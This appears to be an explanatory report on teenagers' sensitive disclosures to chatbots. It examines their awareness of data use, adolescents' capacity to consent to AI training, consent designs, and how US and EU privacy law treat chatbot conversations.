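McBain and colleagues also asked young people who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot whether they had told anyone about it. (The "disclosure" in the paper's title means telling other people, not the chatbot.) Sixty-three percent had told no one, 28 percent had told a friend, and 16 percent had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor. For many of them, the chatbot company may hold the only record that they asked for help.

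Parents often don't know that their teenagers use chatbots. In Pew's survey, 64 percent of teenagers said they used them, while 51 percent of parents thought their teenager did and another 28 percent were unsure. Forty-two percent of parents had never talked with their teenager about chatbots. Only 18 percent were comfortable with a chatbot giving their teenager emotional support, and 58 percent were not. A parent who controls the training setting on a linked account may therefore be deciding whether their teenager's conversations can be used for training without knowing that those conversations exist, and might not approve of them.

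### What they know about storage and training

The large surveys contain almost no data on whether teenagers know that companies store chats, let staff read them or train on them. Pew's closest published question is about how confident teenagers feel using chatbots. Among users, 41 percent were extremely or very confident, but a teenager can be confident using ChatGPT without knowing what OpenAI does with the conversation. Pew's published questions for parents do not cover training either. Pew has not released all its questions, so it may have asked more about this.

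Robb and Mann call teenagers "likely unaware" of the broad rights that companion platforms claim over what users type. Their survey did not test this, though it is a reasonable guess. The Digital Wellness Lab asked teenagers how concerned they were about the collection and use of their personal information, which measures worry rather than knowledge. Its questionnaire also lists "Your conversations are private" among possible reasons for using an AI companion, which a teenager could read as a statement of fact.

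Interviews give a better sense of how adolescents think about their data, though not of how many think that way. In *Understanding Adolescents' Perceptions of Benefits and Risks in Health AI Technologies* (2025), researchers interviewed adolescents about imagined medical tools, including ScribeBot, which listens to a doctor's appointment and takes notes. The participants accepted it for a general check-up but were uncomfortable with it for conversations about mental health, sex or drugs. Some worried more about their parents seeing the information than the public seeing it. A few had no privacy concerns because they did not know how anyone could take advantage of their data.

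Younger children can be surprised to learn that AI can reuse what they say. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), middle school students played a game in which AI agents imitated them. Afterwards, one said they had learned that "AI can take what you say and reuse it elsewhere online". Another was frightened when the AI guessed that they liked dinosaurs, which they had never mentioned. Teenagers also bring up privacy without a researcher present. Zhu's *AI Is Turning Too Human* (2026) analyzed posts about AI on r/teenagers, a Reddit forum, and found that control over personal information was a recurring theme. But people who post about privacy probably care about it more than most.

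There is more evidence about the general public. In DuckDuckGo's *56% of AI enthusiasts (and a third of all users) tell chatbots* (2026), 53 percent of people did not know, or were not sure, that companies train on their conversations, and only 25 percent knew that the government can subpoena chats. DuckDuckGo sells itself as a private alternative to Google, so it benefits from such results. But people may also claim they already knew a fact when a survey mentions it, which would make the public look better informed than it is. There is no comparable figure for teenagers, who do not necessarily know less than adults, since many of them use chatbots more.

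We also don't know how many teenagers have changed a training setting, but few of the adults Kaleva and colleagues interviewed had used any privacy or security setting.

A good test would describe a situation and ask teenagers to predict what happens. For example, a girl tells a chatbot about her self-harm in March, deletes the chat in April and opts out of training in May. The test would ask who could have read the chat, and whether a model released in June, or one released the next year, could have been trained on it. Many adults would probably fail, given the mistaken beliefs about deletion that Malki and colleagues found. The same questions could show whether a new notice or setting helps. This kind of testing is rare. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) reviewed 100 studies and found that, for most risks, researchers had only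 proposed safeguards, and that they had evaluated very few.

### Whether a friendlier chatbot invites more disclosure

Teenagers may also reveal more to a chatbot that seems to care about them. *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) compared two styles of conversation in a preregistered online experiment with 284 pairs of parents and adolescents aged 11 to 15. Each participant read two short transcripts, in random order, in which a student complains that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project.

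In one transcript, the chatbot has a "relational" style. It tells the student "I care" and promises to always be there to listen. In the other, it has a "transparent" style. It points out that AI has no feelings and gives similar advice in a more neutral tone. The chatbot doesn't explain what happens to the student's words in either transcript, so "transparent" here doesn't refer to openness about data.

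| Preferred style | Adolescents | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | 66.8% | 53.4% |
| Transparent | 13.8% | 28.8% |
| Both equally | 19.4% | 17.8% |

These percentages leave out participants who were unsure or did not want to talk to either chatbot. With them included, about 60 percent of the adolescents and 50 percent of the parents preferred the relational style. Parents were more cautious, but they still chose the relational chatbot more often than the other one.

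On a five-point scale, the adolescents rated the relational chatbot as emotionally closer (3.62 versus 2.83) and more human-like (4.03 versus 3.30). Its lead on trust was smaller (3.95 versus 3.64) and is less certain, because the researchers do not list trust among the effects that held up in their further checks. Kim and colleagues conclude that adolescents found the two styles equally helpful, but this is doubtful. The relational chatbot scored 0.41 points higher for helpfulness, a wider gap than for trust, though the difference was not statistically significant.

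Adolescents who preferred the relational style tended to be more anxious than those who preferred the transparent one, and their parents reported weaker family relationships. The girl in the example might well be in this group. But the experiment can't show whether anxiety makes a friendly chatbot more appealing or whether something else explains both.

Kim and colleagues did not measure disclosure, because the adolescents read someone else's conversation with a chatbot instead of having their own. Earlier research has linked human-like language to a greater willingness to disclose, so the friendlier style could plausibly draw out more. But the relational chatbot also asks "Want to talk about it?", while the transparent one never asks a question. To separate the effect of warmth from the effect of being asked, researchers would have to assign adolescents to live chatbots that vary one feature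 at a time and count what they reveal.

### What the surveys miss

Most of these surveys reach teenagers through their parents. Pew lost 449 of 2,067 eligible households because the parent did not agree to let it contact the teenager. If 20 percent of those teenagers had used a chatbot for emotional support, including them would raise Pew's figure only from 12 to about 14 percent:

(1,458 × 12 + 449 × 20) ÷ 1,907 = 13.9

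Dishonest answers could matter more. A teenager may fill in the survey on a family computer with a parent in the room, and the Digital Wellness Lab encouraged participants to tell a parent they were taking part. Robb and Mann warn that teenagers may under-report behavior they see as a problem. If a third of those who had sought emotional support denied it, the true figure would be 18 percent rather than Pew's 12 percent.

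Reading the chats themselves can avoid some of these problems. For *Understanding Generative AI Risks for Youth* (2025), researchers interviewed young people separately from their parents and collected 344 chat logs from 11 participants. The logs show what participants typed, but 11 volunteers are not enough to establish how common such messages are. Participants under 18 also needed a parent's consent, which probably excluded teenagers with the most to hide.

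Even a perfect test of knowledge would not measure how much the facts matter to teenagers when they type a message. The girl might know that OpenAI can train on her message and send it anyway, because she is frightened and nobody else is awake, or because she has thought about it and doesn't mind. Some of the adolescents who discussed ScribeBot were willing to accept a privacy risk if their data would improve patient care. Researchers use different methods to study decision-making capacity, including whether a 15-year-old can weigh such a choice.

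## Whether adolescents can give meaningful consent

Doctors and medical researchers have long had to judge whether to accept a 15-year-old's consent. They have a working definition of consent and ways to test whether a young patient can give it, but they developed both for treatments and medical studies.

### What a valid yes requires

Valid consent requires that a person is well informed, decides freely and has the capacity to decide. *Medical decision-making in children and adolescents* (Grootens-Wiegers, Hein and colleagues, 2017) divides capacity into four required abilities: expressing a choice, understanding the facts, reasoning about risks and benefits, and appreciating how the facts apply to one's own life. Someone who has all four abilities can still be unable to use them in some situations, such as under stress or pressure from friends.

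A company might ask the invented 15-year-old for permission to train on her message about self-harm, sertraline and Corbel Lane. To be well informed, she would need to know that staff may read the message, that the company may use it in models it has not yet designed, and that deleting it later will not change a model already trained on it. *Reconsenting paediatric research participants for use of identifying data* (Murdoch, Jandura and Caulfield, 2022) reports that Canadian courts expect medical researchers to give "full and frank disclosure" of the facts, probabilities and opinions that a reasonable person would consider. An AI company would struggle to meet that standard because it can't know how likely a future model is to memorize her message. It could at least tell her that the risk is probably low but uncertain.

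An adolescent understands what she is consenting to if she can explain it in her own words. The hardest part to understand is probably that a model may retain information the company has deleted.

Appreciation requires more, because the girl might know that companies train on chats without realizing that this includes what she typed last night. In the interviews for *Understanding Adolescents' Perceptions of Benefits and Risks in Health AI Technologies* about ScribeBot, an imagined note-taking tool, one adolescent asked of their medical data, "Who would really care to look at it?" That may be a fair point about strangers, but plenty of people at the girl's school would care. Other adolescents in the study feared hackers, or companies reusing a recording for their own purposes, but were unsure how a leak would happen.

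To reason about whether to allow training on her health disclosures, an adolescent would have to weigh a small chance of serious harm against a benefit that goes mostly to other people. She must then say yes or no, which she has not done if training is on by default and she has never opened the settings.

She is free to refuse in that she can still use ChatGPT with training off, unless a parent controls the setting. But teenagers may find it harder than adults to refuse someone in authority. Grisso (2003) compared 927 adolescents with 466 young adults on decisions that defendants face, such as whether to accept a plea agreement. The adolescents more often made choices that reflected compliance with authority. A settings page is much less intimidating than a prosecutor, but she might find it hard to refuse a request from a chatbot that has just comforted her.

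### What the capacity studies found

In an early and widely cited study, *The Competency of Children and Adolescents to Make Informed Treatment Decisions* (1982), Weithorn and Campbell interviewed 96 people aged 9, 14, 18 or 21 about imaginary treatment dilemmas. One question, reproduced in *Child's assent in research*, was "What happens if a person is taking insulin and misses one injection?" The 14-year-olds were about as good as the adults at understanding and reasoning. The 9-year-olds were worse at both but still chose reasonable treatments.

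The study had only about 24 people at each age, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between 14-year-olds and adults. Participants also discussed someone else's illness, which is easier than deciding about one's own.

In the 2014 paper *Accuracy of the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research (MacCAT-CR)*, the Dutch researchers Hein, Troost and colleagues tested 161 hospital patients aged 6 to 18 who faced a real decision because they were eligible for medical research. An interviewer explained the research to each child in simple language and tested the four abilities along the way, which took 15 to 20 minutes. The results matched separate expert judgments fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.78.

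Children younger than 9.6 years were unlikely to pass, and those older than 11.2 were likely to. The best single cutoff was 10.4 years. Of the children who passed, 81 percent were older than that, and of those who failed, 84 percent were younger.

The girl is well above the cutoff, but the patients' average age was only 10.6, so the study included few people her age. The children also had a guided explanation of one medical study. A teenager who clicks through a chatbot's terms gets no such explanation, so the result can't show that she understands them.

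The children's results also varied with what they had to decide. In their follow-up, *Key factors in children's competence to consent to clinical research*, Hein, Troost and colleagues (2015) report that 31 of 36 children passed when the proposed research was simple, compared with 69 of 125 when it involved complications such as a placebo. Complexity no longer made a significant difference after the researchers accounted for age and intelligence. They suggest that a clear explanation may have offset the added complexity.

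Biobanks are the closest medical parallel to AI training. They store blood and tissue for decades, often for research that no one has planned yet. *Adolescent Assent and Reconsent for Biobanking* (Kasperbauer and Halverson, 2021) describes a study in which McGregor and Ott used the same kind of interview to test people aged 12 to 24 on biobank consent. After adjusting for health literacy and family affluence, they found no significant age differences in overall capacity. But health literacy usually improves with age, so the adjustment may have hidden part of the difference that matters in practice.

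Younger adolescents did less well in two other studies. In *Capacity to Consent to Research Among Adolescent-Parent Dyads in Rakai, Uganda* (2023), the youngest group scored 3.0 points lower than parents and guardians on a capacity test, and the researchers supported independent consent only for middle and late adolescents. *A randomized study of a method for optimizing adolescent assent* involved 64 pairs of adolescents and parents considering an asthma trial. The younger adolescents understood the procedures and their rights as well as the older ones did, but understood the risks and benefits less well. Older adolescents and parents learned more about the risks and benefits when researchers spoke to them separately.

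A teenager with a mental health problem may still have capacity. Warren, Aaron and colleagues tested 120 boys aged 10 to 17 in psychiatric hospitals on the abilities a defendant needs at trial. Most did relatively well, although psychiatric problems contributed to some boys' difficulties. So we can't conclude that the girl is unable to decide from her self-harm or her sertraline.

No published study appears to have tested whether minors can consent to AI training. Woolard, Reppucci and Redding (1996) called the broader evidence on children's decision-making "fragile." The medical studies make it plausible that most 15-year-olds could understand a good explanation of training, but they don't show that any company has provided one.

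### A calm decision and a midnight message

Psychologists distinguish "cold" thinking, which people do calmly, from "hot" thinking under strong emotion or social pressure. *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity* (Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues, 2019) examined both in 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 from 11 countries.

The researchers measured the abilities behind calm reasoning by testing memory and counting how many words people could produce in a minute. They measured self-restraint with a gambling game, a puzzle that rewarded thinking before moving, and a choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. They also asked people how well they resisted pressure from friends.

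Reasoning ability reached adult levels at around 16, while self-restraint was still improving after 18. The pattern for reasoning was similar in every country except Jordan. The pattern for self-restraint varied much more between countries, and in Jordan and Kenya self-restraint did not change significantly with age. Across the whole sample, age explained only 9 percent of the variation in self-restraint, so it is a poor guide to how much self-restraint a particular person has.

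Icenogle and colleagues propose two legal age limits: perhaps 16 for decisions made without time pressure, strong emotion or coercion, and 18 or older for decisions where those are likely to affect judgment. Changing a training setting on a quiet afternoon is the first kind of decision. The girl is a year below the limit for it, but many 15-year-olds reason as well as the average 16-year-old.

Her decision to send the message at midnight is closer to a hot one, because she is frightened and wants an answer. But the tests measured impatience and risk-taking, not despair, so it is unclear how well their results apply to her.

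Grootens-Wiegers and colleagues give an example of capacity failing in practice. Elsa, a girl with diabetes, could skillfully adjust her own insulin pump at 10. At secondary school she still understood how diabetes works, but she hid her illness from her friends and often took the pump off, and at 14 she ended up in intensive care.

Adolescents using a chatbot are rarely calm enough to weigh consent at the same time as they know what they will disclose. When a girl opens her account, she may be calm but have no idea that she will write about self-harm six months later. When she writes that message at midnight, she knows what she is disclosing but is too distressed to think about AI training. Sending it shows that she wants help, but it doesn't show that she agrees to any other use of what she wrote.

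A company could keep a teenager's new chats out of training for a week, then ask her permission to use them when she is calmer and knows what she wrote. Adults would benefit too, since Icenogle and colleagues warn that even young adults may decide badly in emotional situations.

### The case for letting teenagers decide

The law lets many minors make serious health decisions. Most US states allow them to consent without a parent to some medical care, usually reproductive care, and to some mental health care, according to the National Register's *Involving Minors in Decisions About Medical and Mental Health Care* (2021). Under the mature minor doctrine, a minor who understands and appreciates the consequences of a treatment may accept or refuse it. If a 15-year-old can agree to confidential therapy, it seems odd that she can't decide whether a company may train AI on what she says about it.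 The treatment decision is probably harder and has greater consequences for her.

However, capacity is only one reason for laws on confidential care. The laws also help a teenager get care she needs when she might otherwise avoid the clinic for fear of her parents' reaction. She doesn't need a company to train on her chats, and she loses almost nothing by refusing. These laws show that society can respect a teenager's decision, but they are a weaker argument for asking her to decide about training.

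Even researchers who rate adolescents' capacity highly often want parents involved. *Informed consent instead of assent is appropriate in children* recommends presuming that children are competent to consent to research from age 12, but also recommends that parents consent until the child reaches adulthood.

### The person she will be later

The best argument against relying on a teenager's consent is that she may feel differently when she is older. A 15-year-old who doesn't care whether a model learns from her message may care a great deal at 25 if she is applying for a job with children. Kasperbauer and Halverson note that moral values and identity are still changing in the teenage years, so someone who understood the facts perfectly at 15 may interpret them differently at 18. By then, a company can delete the message but can't easily remove its influence from a trained model.

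Like AI training, many medical decisions are irreversible, but a doctor can usually describe their likely results. An adolescent who consents to AI training agrees to uses that nobody can yet describe, in models that may be far better than current ones at linking her words to her.

This is a good reason to be cautious about accepting her consent, but not about accepting her refusal, because if she refuses at 15 she can still agree at 18. Research ethics has long distinguished between the two. The Belmont Report, a 1979 document that shaped US research rules, treated a child's objection to research as generally decisive even if the child was too young to consent. On a linked ChatGPT account, by contrast, only the parent can opt out of training.

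### When parents decide

Parents usually know their child well, have legal responsibility for her, and can think about the decision when she is too upset to. They may also be better than she is at imagining how an old disclosure could hurt her as an adult. US federal law requires parental consent before online services collect data from children under 13, but Brookings (2026) notes that it has no similar requirement for those aged 13 to 17.

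Parental consent is also the norm in research on teenagers' chats. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) used 253 conversations donated by 11 people aged 13 to 21 from Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters. The researchers obtained parental consent and the young people's assent.

A parent can't judge how sensitive a child's chats are without knowing what is in them. A mother asked to allow training on her daughter's conversations may therefore ask to read them first. If the girl confided in a chatbot partly because she was afraid of being found out, a parental consent procedure meant to protect her privacy could expose her secret to the people she most wanted to keep it from.

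According to *Observational research with adolescents*, ethics committees may waive parental permission for minimal-risk research with adolescents if that is the best way to protect them.

Parents are not always cautious judges either. In the Dutch hospital study, parents gave opinions on 60 children who failed the interview, and considered 33 of them able to make a well-considered decision. Kasperbauer and Halverson also report that parents tend to dominate consent discussions about genetics research, while adolescents mostly ask minor practical questions. A family's joint decision may therefore be mainly the parent's.

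It would be safer to let either the parent or the girl turn training off without telling anyone why. The parent doesn't need to read any of her chats to do so.

### The case for limiting the use itself

One could also argue that nobody, of any age, can give meaningful consent to training on chats. Both adults and adolescents misunderstand important facts about biobanks, such as that biobanks keep samples indefinitely and share them, and many adult chatbot users believe that deleting a chat makes a model forget it. Even an expert can't predict what a future model will memorize. Chats also often contain information about other people, such as a worried mother's daughter, and the user can't give consent for them.

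On this view, lawmakers should restrict what companies may do with chats instead of asking users to approve it. They could ban training on health disclosures, or allow it only for narrow purposes such as improving answers about self-harm.

The argument is persuasive about broad, permanent permissions but less so about narrow ones. Consent requires enough knowledge to make a sensible choice. If it required complete knowledge, hardly anyone could join a medical study. "May we use this conversation to improve our answers about self-harm?" is much easier to understand than "May we use your content to improve our services?" A total ban would also overrule people who want to help, including the adolescents who would accept some privacy risk to improve patient care.

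In medical research, an ethics committee must approve a study before researchers invite anyone to join it, so participants don't have to spot every danger themselves. Chatbot users typically have only a setting that controls whether their conversations are used for training.

The strongest objection to excluding minors' chats is that models may become worse at helping teenagers. A model that has learned mainly from adults could misread teenage slang or miss an indirect mention of self-harm. But developers can test for some of these weaknesses without using minors' private chats. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 simulated conversations with a teenager about suicide, self-harm, unsafe medical advice and unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. Saha and colleagues cite a 2025 study of 25 chatbots in 75 simulated adolescent crises, in which companion chatbots did worse than general-purpose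 ones.

Simulations can reveal faults, but a simulated teenager may not write like a real one, so donated chats could help. For *Understanding Generative AI Risks for Youth*, researchers recruited parents first and then invited their children. They explained the procedure to both, answered questions and told them they could withdraw at any time. Each participant received a $15 gift card. A large AI company could afford to do this with thousands of families, though it would still miss most teenagers who hide their chats from their parents. Excluding minors by default would therefore have a downside, but probably a much smaller one than if their ordinary chats were the only source.

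### Four designs compared

Companies could combine several of these arrangements. A company that does not know who is under 18 could use age estimation to apply the others.

| Design | If the girl does nothing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in with assent | Her chats stay out of training | Asking a parent may expose what she wrote |
| Fresh choice at 18 | It depends on how the company treats silence | Models may have trained on her chats already |
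| Exclusion of minors by default | Her chats stay out of training | Developers learn less from real teenagers |
| Age estimation | Her chats stay out if the software recognizes her as a minor | The company has to look for signs of age in everyone's data |

Assent is a minor's own agreement, given alongside a parent's legal consent. Georgia Tech's *Assent Document for Enrolling Minors in a Research Study* (2026), for a project on designing a mental health chatbot, tells teenagers that a parent is aware of the project but that taking part is their own choice. Geisinger, a US health system, gives 15- to 17-year-olds a separate form for its genetics program and lets them decide independently of their parents.

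An AI company could similarly give teenagers a short explanation, ask a few questions to check that they understood it, and accept their consent only if they answered correctly. Opt-in would probably yield less data, and volunteers may differ from other users, but large collections can work this way. Vanderbilt University's biobank, BioVU, began as opt-out and later became opt-in, while Anthropic switched from opt-in to opt-out in 2025.

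Asking the girl again at 18 would let her revisit an earlier decision, whether she or her parents made it. Murdoch and colleagues argue that Canadian researchers should seek explicit, informed consent when a young participant gains the capacity to decide, rather than infer it from continued participation. By that standard, her continued use of ChatGPT after her birthday would not count as consent. Critics object that biobanks may struggle to find former participants, and that those who reply may differ from those who don't. The first problem is much smaller for a chatbot company, which can ask her the next time she logs in.

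The company would still need a rule for people who never answer. In a survey of 211 adolescents in British Columbia, described by Kasperbauer and Halverson, 55 percent said it was important for biobanks to ask for consent again at adulthood, but 54 percent would let a biobank keep their samples if it couldn't reach them. Among parents, the figures were 67 and 47 percent. *Anticipatory Waivers of Consent for Pediatric Biobanking* (Hartsock, Schwartz and colleagues, 2019) proposes allowing continued use after three failed attempts to contact someone who enrolled after the age of 12. For those who enrolled younger, the biobank would need explicit consent.

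People who support keeping a blood sample might not support keeping a conversation. Boston Children's Hospital has a more cautious rule for samples. If it can't reach a donor at 18, it stops new research on the sample but does not take back what it has already shared. The equivalent for chats would be to leave them out of future training but keep using existing models.

But the girl would get that choice three years after she wrote the message, and the company might have trained several models on it by then. The company could avoid this by keeping her chats out of training until she turned 18. However, it would then have to store her account of self-harm for three years, and the account could leak in that time. Deleting the message would be safer than keeping it so that she could decide later.

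A company that excludes minors' chats from training by default doesn't need a teenager's permission or have to store her chats for long. The default also protects her when she is too upset to think about settings, but it would not cover what her mother or friends type about her. It works only if the company knows she is a minor, and many teenagers give a false age.

Software can estimate a user's age, but it makes mistakes. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, of whom 100,000 are minors. If the software correctly flags 90 percent of the minors and wrongly flags 5 percent of the adults, it misses 10,000 minors and flags 45,000 adults. A more cautious setting might flag 98 percent of the minors but also 20 percent of the adults. It would then miss only 2,000 minors but flag 180,000 adults.

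For training, the more cautious setting is clearly better. The company loses some data, but an adult wrongly flagged as a minor loses only the chance to contribute. Adults' privacy is at greater risk if the same estimate also limits what the chatbot will discuss, because they will want to correct it and may have to upload an identity document or a photo of their face. A company can reduce that risk by excluding anyone who might be a minor from training, but restricting the chatbot only for users who are very likely to be minors.

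## How privacy law treats conversations with chatbots

American privacy law depends mainly on who holds the information, while European law depends more on what the information is and how a company wants to use it. How well the law protects the invented 15-year-old's message about self-harm and sertraline therefore depends on where she lives and whom she tells.

### Is a message to a chatbot medical data?

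If the girl told a doctor that she had started hurting herself again, HIPAA would restrict what the clinic could do with its record of the conversation. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces this law. According to HHS's *Covered Entities and Business Associates*, it binds health insurers, data clearinghouses and providers who exchange certain information electronically, such as insurance claims. It also binds their "business associates", the contractors that handle patients' information on their behalf. Other organizations don't have to comply, and that includes OpenAI when she types the same sentence into ordinary ChatGPT.

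HIPAA can apply to the same software in one setting and not in another. In guidance for app developers, HHS (2016) gives a company that manages a hospital's patient portal as an example of a business associate. If an AI company supplied a hospital's chatbot under a similar contract, HIPAA would cover the conversations, even if the chatbot used the same model as ChatGPT. The hospital could still remove identifiers under Safe Harbor and share the rest.

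Once a hospital sends a record to an outside app at the patient's request, HIPAA no longer covers the app's copy, as JD Supra's *New HIPAA Guidance for Medical App* explains. This affects people who connect their medical records to ChatGPT Health. An article excerpted in EPIC's *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA* (2026) warns that a hospital can't sell a diagnosis to an advertiser, whereas OpenAI "faces no such federal constraint today." That slightly overstates the difference, because a company that breaks its own privacy promises can violate federal consumer law.

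### What protects health chats outside HIPAA?

Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital* names federal consumer law and state privacy laws as possible substitutes for HIPAA. The main federal law is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission accused BetterHelp, an online counseling service, of sharing users' mental health information for advertising after promising to keep it confidential (Awesome Capital, *The most honest health conversations*, 2026). BetterHelp agreed in 2023 to pay $7.8 million.

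OpenAI and Google openly state that they train on consumers' chats by default, so the FTC would struggle to call the practice deceptive under Section 5. To show that it was unfair, the agency would have to prove a substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid, and the companies would point to their opt-out settings. Section 5 works well against broken promises, so the FTC would have a much easier case if OpenAI trained its foundation models on ChatGPT Health conversations, which it has promised not to do.

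The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule requires some companies outside HIPAA to tell people when their health data leak. In September 2026 the agency rescinded a Biden-era policy that had required such warnings from health apps and smart devices, according to Law360's *FTC Chucks Biden-Era Health App Breach Notification Rule*. Despite the headline, this did not repeal the rule itself, though the FTC may now apply it to fewer apps.

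Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act, which took effect for most companies in March 2024, covers information that is linkable to a person and reveals their past, present or future health. A company needs consent to collect this information, unless it needs the information to provide something the person has asked for. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. The Act's definition of "collect" includes processing data the company already holds.

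The Act seems to require separate consent for a company to train on Washington residents' health disclosures. A chatbot has to process the girl's message to answer it, but the company doesn't have to train on it, since ChatGPT also works for people who opt out. The company could reply that it de-identifies chats first, which would take them outside the Act if nobody could reasonably link them to a person. That defense would be risky because de-identification software often misses details. Individuals can sue under the Act, so a court may eventually have to decide.

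Maryland's privacy law, in force since October 2025, is stricter as written. Companies may process health data only when strictly necessary to provide a product or service the consumer requested, even if the consumer consents to other uses.

California is more permissive. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) classes health information as sensitive and lets people limit how a business uses it. But the business may still use the information to improve its own service, which is how AI companies describe training. Captain Compliance's *Medical Records, AI Platforms, and the Legal Protection That Vanishes at Upload* notes that the state also has a medical confidentiality act that reaches beyond HIPAA. The act covers apps marketed as mental health services, so it probably would not cover a general-purpose chatbot.

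### When does an AI company become an eavesdropper?

California's 1967 wiretap law forbids outsiders to listen in on a conversation without everyone's consent, and victims can claim $5,000 per violation. The law doesn't treat a participant in a conversation as an eavesdropper, so it probably doesn't help the girl against OpenAI, which is the other party when she uses ChatGPT. It could help someone who types into a chat window on a clinic's website without knowing that an outside AI company receives the words.

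Judges disagree about how to treat a company that supplies a clinic's chatbot. Some treat the vendor as the clinic's tool, like a tape recorder, unless it uses the conversation for its own purposes. Others ask only whether the vendor is able to use it that way. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), callers to companies such as Verizon sued over Google software that transcribed their calls and suggested replies to the staff. A federal judge in San Francisco refused to dismiss the case, because the callers had plausibly alleged that Google was able to use the calls to train its models, and they didn't have to show that it had done so.

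That ruling only let the lawsuit continue, and other judges may prefer the narrower test. If courts adopt the broader test, however, a vendor would be safer with a contract and technical controls that prevent it from training on the data than with a promise not to.

In August 2025 a San Francisco jury found Meta liable under a related section of the same law for recording what women entered into Flo, a period-tracking app. Meta's software inside the app had sent the company information about their periods and pregnancies. The case didn't involve a chatbot, but a jury might see little difference between typing the same answers into an app's questionnaire and into a chat window.

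### Can a court read someone's chats?

Confidential conversations with a lawyer or therapist are usually privileged, which means a court can't force anyone to reveal them. In *United States v. Heppner*, the defendant, Bradley Heppner, claimed this protection for his conversations with the chatbot Claude. He had used Claude after receiving a grand jury subpoena, and the FBI seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges when it searched his home, according to HSF Kramer's *New York court finds that client chats with Claude are not privileged* (2026).

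In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled for the government, finding that attorney-client privilege did not protect Heppner's conversations with Claude. Claude is not a lawyer, and Heppner had put information from his lawyers into a public AI tool. Anthropic's privacy policy also counted against him because it allowed the company to train on conversations and disclose them to the authorities. The judge rejected a second claim, for the protection given to material prepared for a court case, because Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use Claude.

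Neither the judge nor the parties knew of an earlier case on these questions. The law firm McDermott argues in *Using AI without waiving privilege* (2026) that the ruling merely applies settled principles to new facts. That seems right, and different facts can lead to a different result. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* cites *Warner v. Gilbarco*, in which a court protected material that a litigant had prepared for her case with the help of AI.

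The girl's message is closer to something a patient tells a therapist. In 1996, the US Supreme Court recognized a privilege for confidential conversations with licensed psychotherapists. A chatbot has no license, so a court would probably not extend that privilege to her chats. If her parents fought over custody, a lawyer might ask for those chats, which would be much easier to obtain than her therapist's notes. *Heppner* shows that a training clause can weaken a user's claim that a conversation was confidential, though it does not directly affect whether companies may train on chats.

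### What does European law require?

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for everything it does with personal data, including training. One basis is consent, and another is "legitimate interest", which OpenAI relies on for training in Europe. To use legitimate interest, a company must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the interest outweighs the rights of the people concerned. The GDPR requires particular care in this last step when the person is a child. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted that legitimate interest could justify training if a company passed all three tests.

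In addition to requiring a legal basis, the GDPR bans the use of health data under Article 9 unless one of ten exceptions applies. Legitimate interest is not one of them. One exception covers information that people have clearly made public themselves, which might include a post on an open forum but not a private chat. For most chatbot makers, the obvious exception is explicit consent, which users do not give by leaving a default setting unchanged.

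The EU's highest court interprets health data broadly. In 2024 it ruled that the term includes customers' online orders for pharmacy-only medicines, even those that need no prescription. A message about self-harm and sertraline is clearly health data too. So on a strict reading, a company can't train on the girl's message without explicit consent, even if legitimate interest covers the rest of its training data.

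AI companies can reply that they don't seek out health data, that they try to remove personal details, and that they can't inspect every message. On similar grounds, the EU's Court of Justice has let search engines wait for a complaint before dealing with sensitive results. A higher court in Cologne followed this approach in May 2025, when it refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public posts. The comparison with search engines is much weaker for private chats, because a chatbot maker receives the disclosure directly from the user instead of finding it in what other people have published.

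### What would the Digital Omnibus change?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes two of them. A new Article 88c would confirm that companies can develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest. A new exception in Article 9 would allow them to process health and other sensitive data that end up in training sets.

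In April 2026, EU member states opposed Article 88c, as Agence Europe reported in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, although the EU's data protection bodies had supported the idea with added safeguards. But on 21 October the Council, which represents the member states, agreed a position that includes a similar provision, now called Article 88bis.

None of this is law yet. According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council and the Commission. A separate part of the Omnibus, in force since July 2026, amended the EU's AI Act and postponed some of its deadlines.

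noyb's *AI* (2026), an article by a privacy campaign group, calls the Council's text a "digital expropriation". The group argues that the text would automatically put AI companies' interests above users' rights, and that its safeguards only repeat existing duties. The second criticism is stronger than the first. As Cornelißen describes it, Article 88bis refers back to the existing rule on legitimate interest, which includes the balancing test. A company might still have to show that its interest outweighs a child's, though it would start from a better position than today.

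For health disclosures, the proposed exception in Article 9 matters more than Article 88bis, which alone would give companies a legal basis for training but leave the ban on using health data in place. Under the Commission's version of the exception, developers would have to try to avoid collecting sensitive data and remove any they found. If removal took disproportionate effort, they would have to keep the data out of the model's answers instead.

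The Council also wants to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Commission had proposed a narrower definition, which would have made it easier for a company to argue that chats it had separated from accounts were no longer personal data.

### How did European cases against chatbots end?

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, went furthest in enforcing privacy law against a chatbot. After a bug on 20 March 2023 let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, it issued an emergency ban and began an investigation. In November 2024 it concluded that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on users' data "without having an adequate legal basis" (Nairametrics, *OpenAI fined 15 million euros for using personal data to train ChatGPT*, 2024). It also found that OpenAI had not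 told users enough. The Garante fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign.

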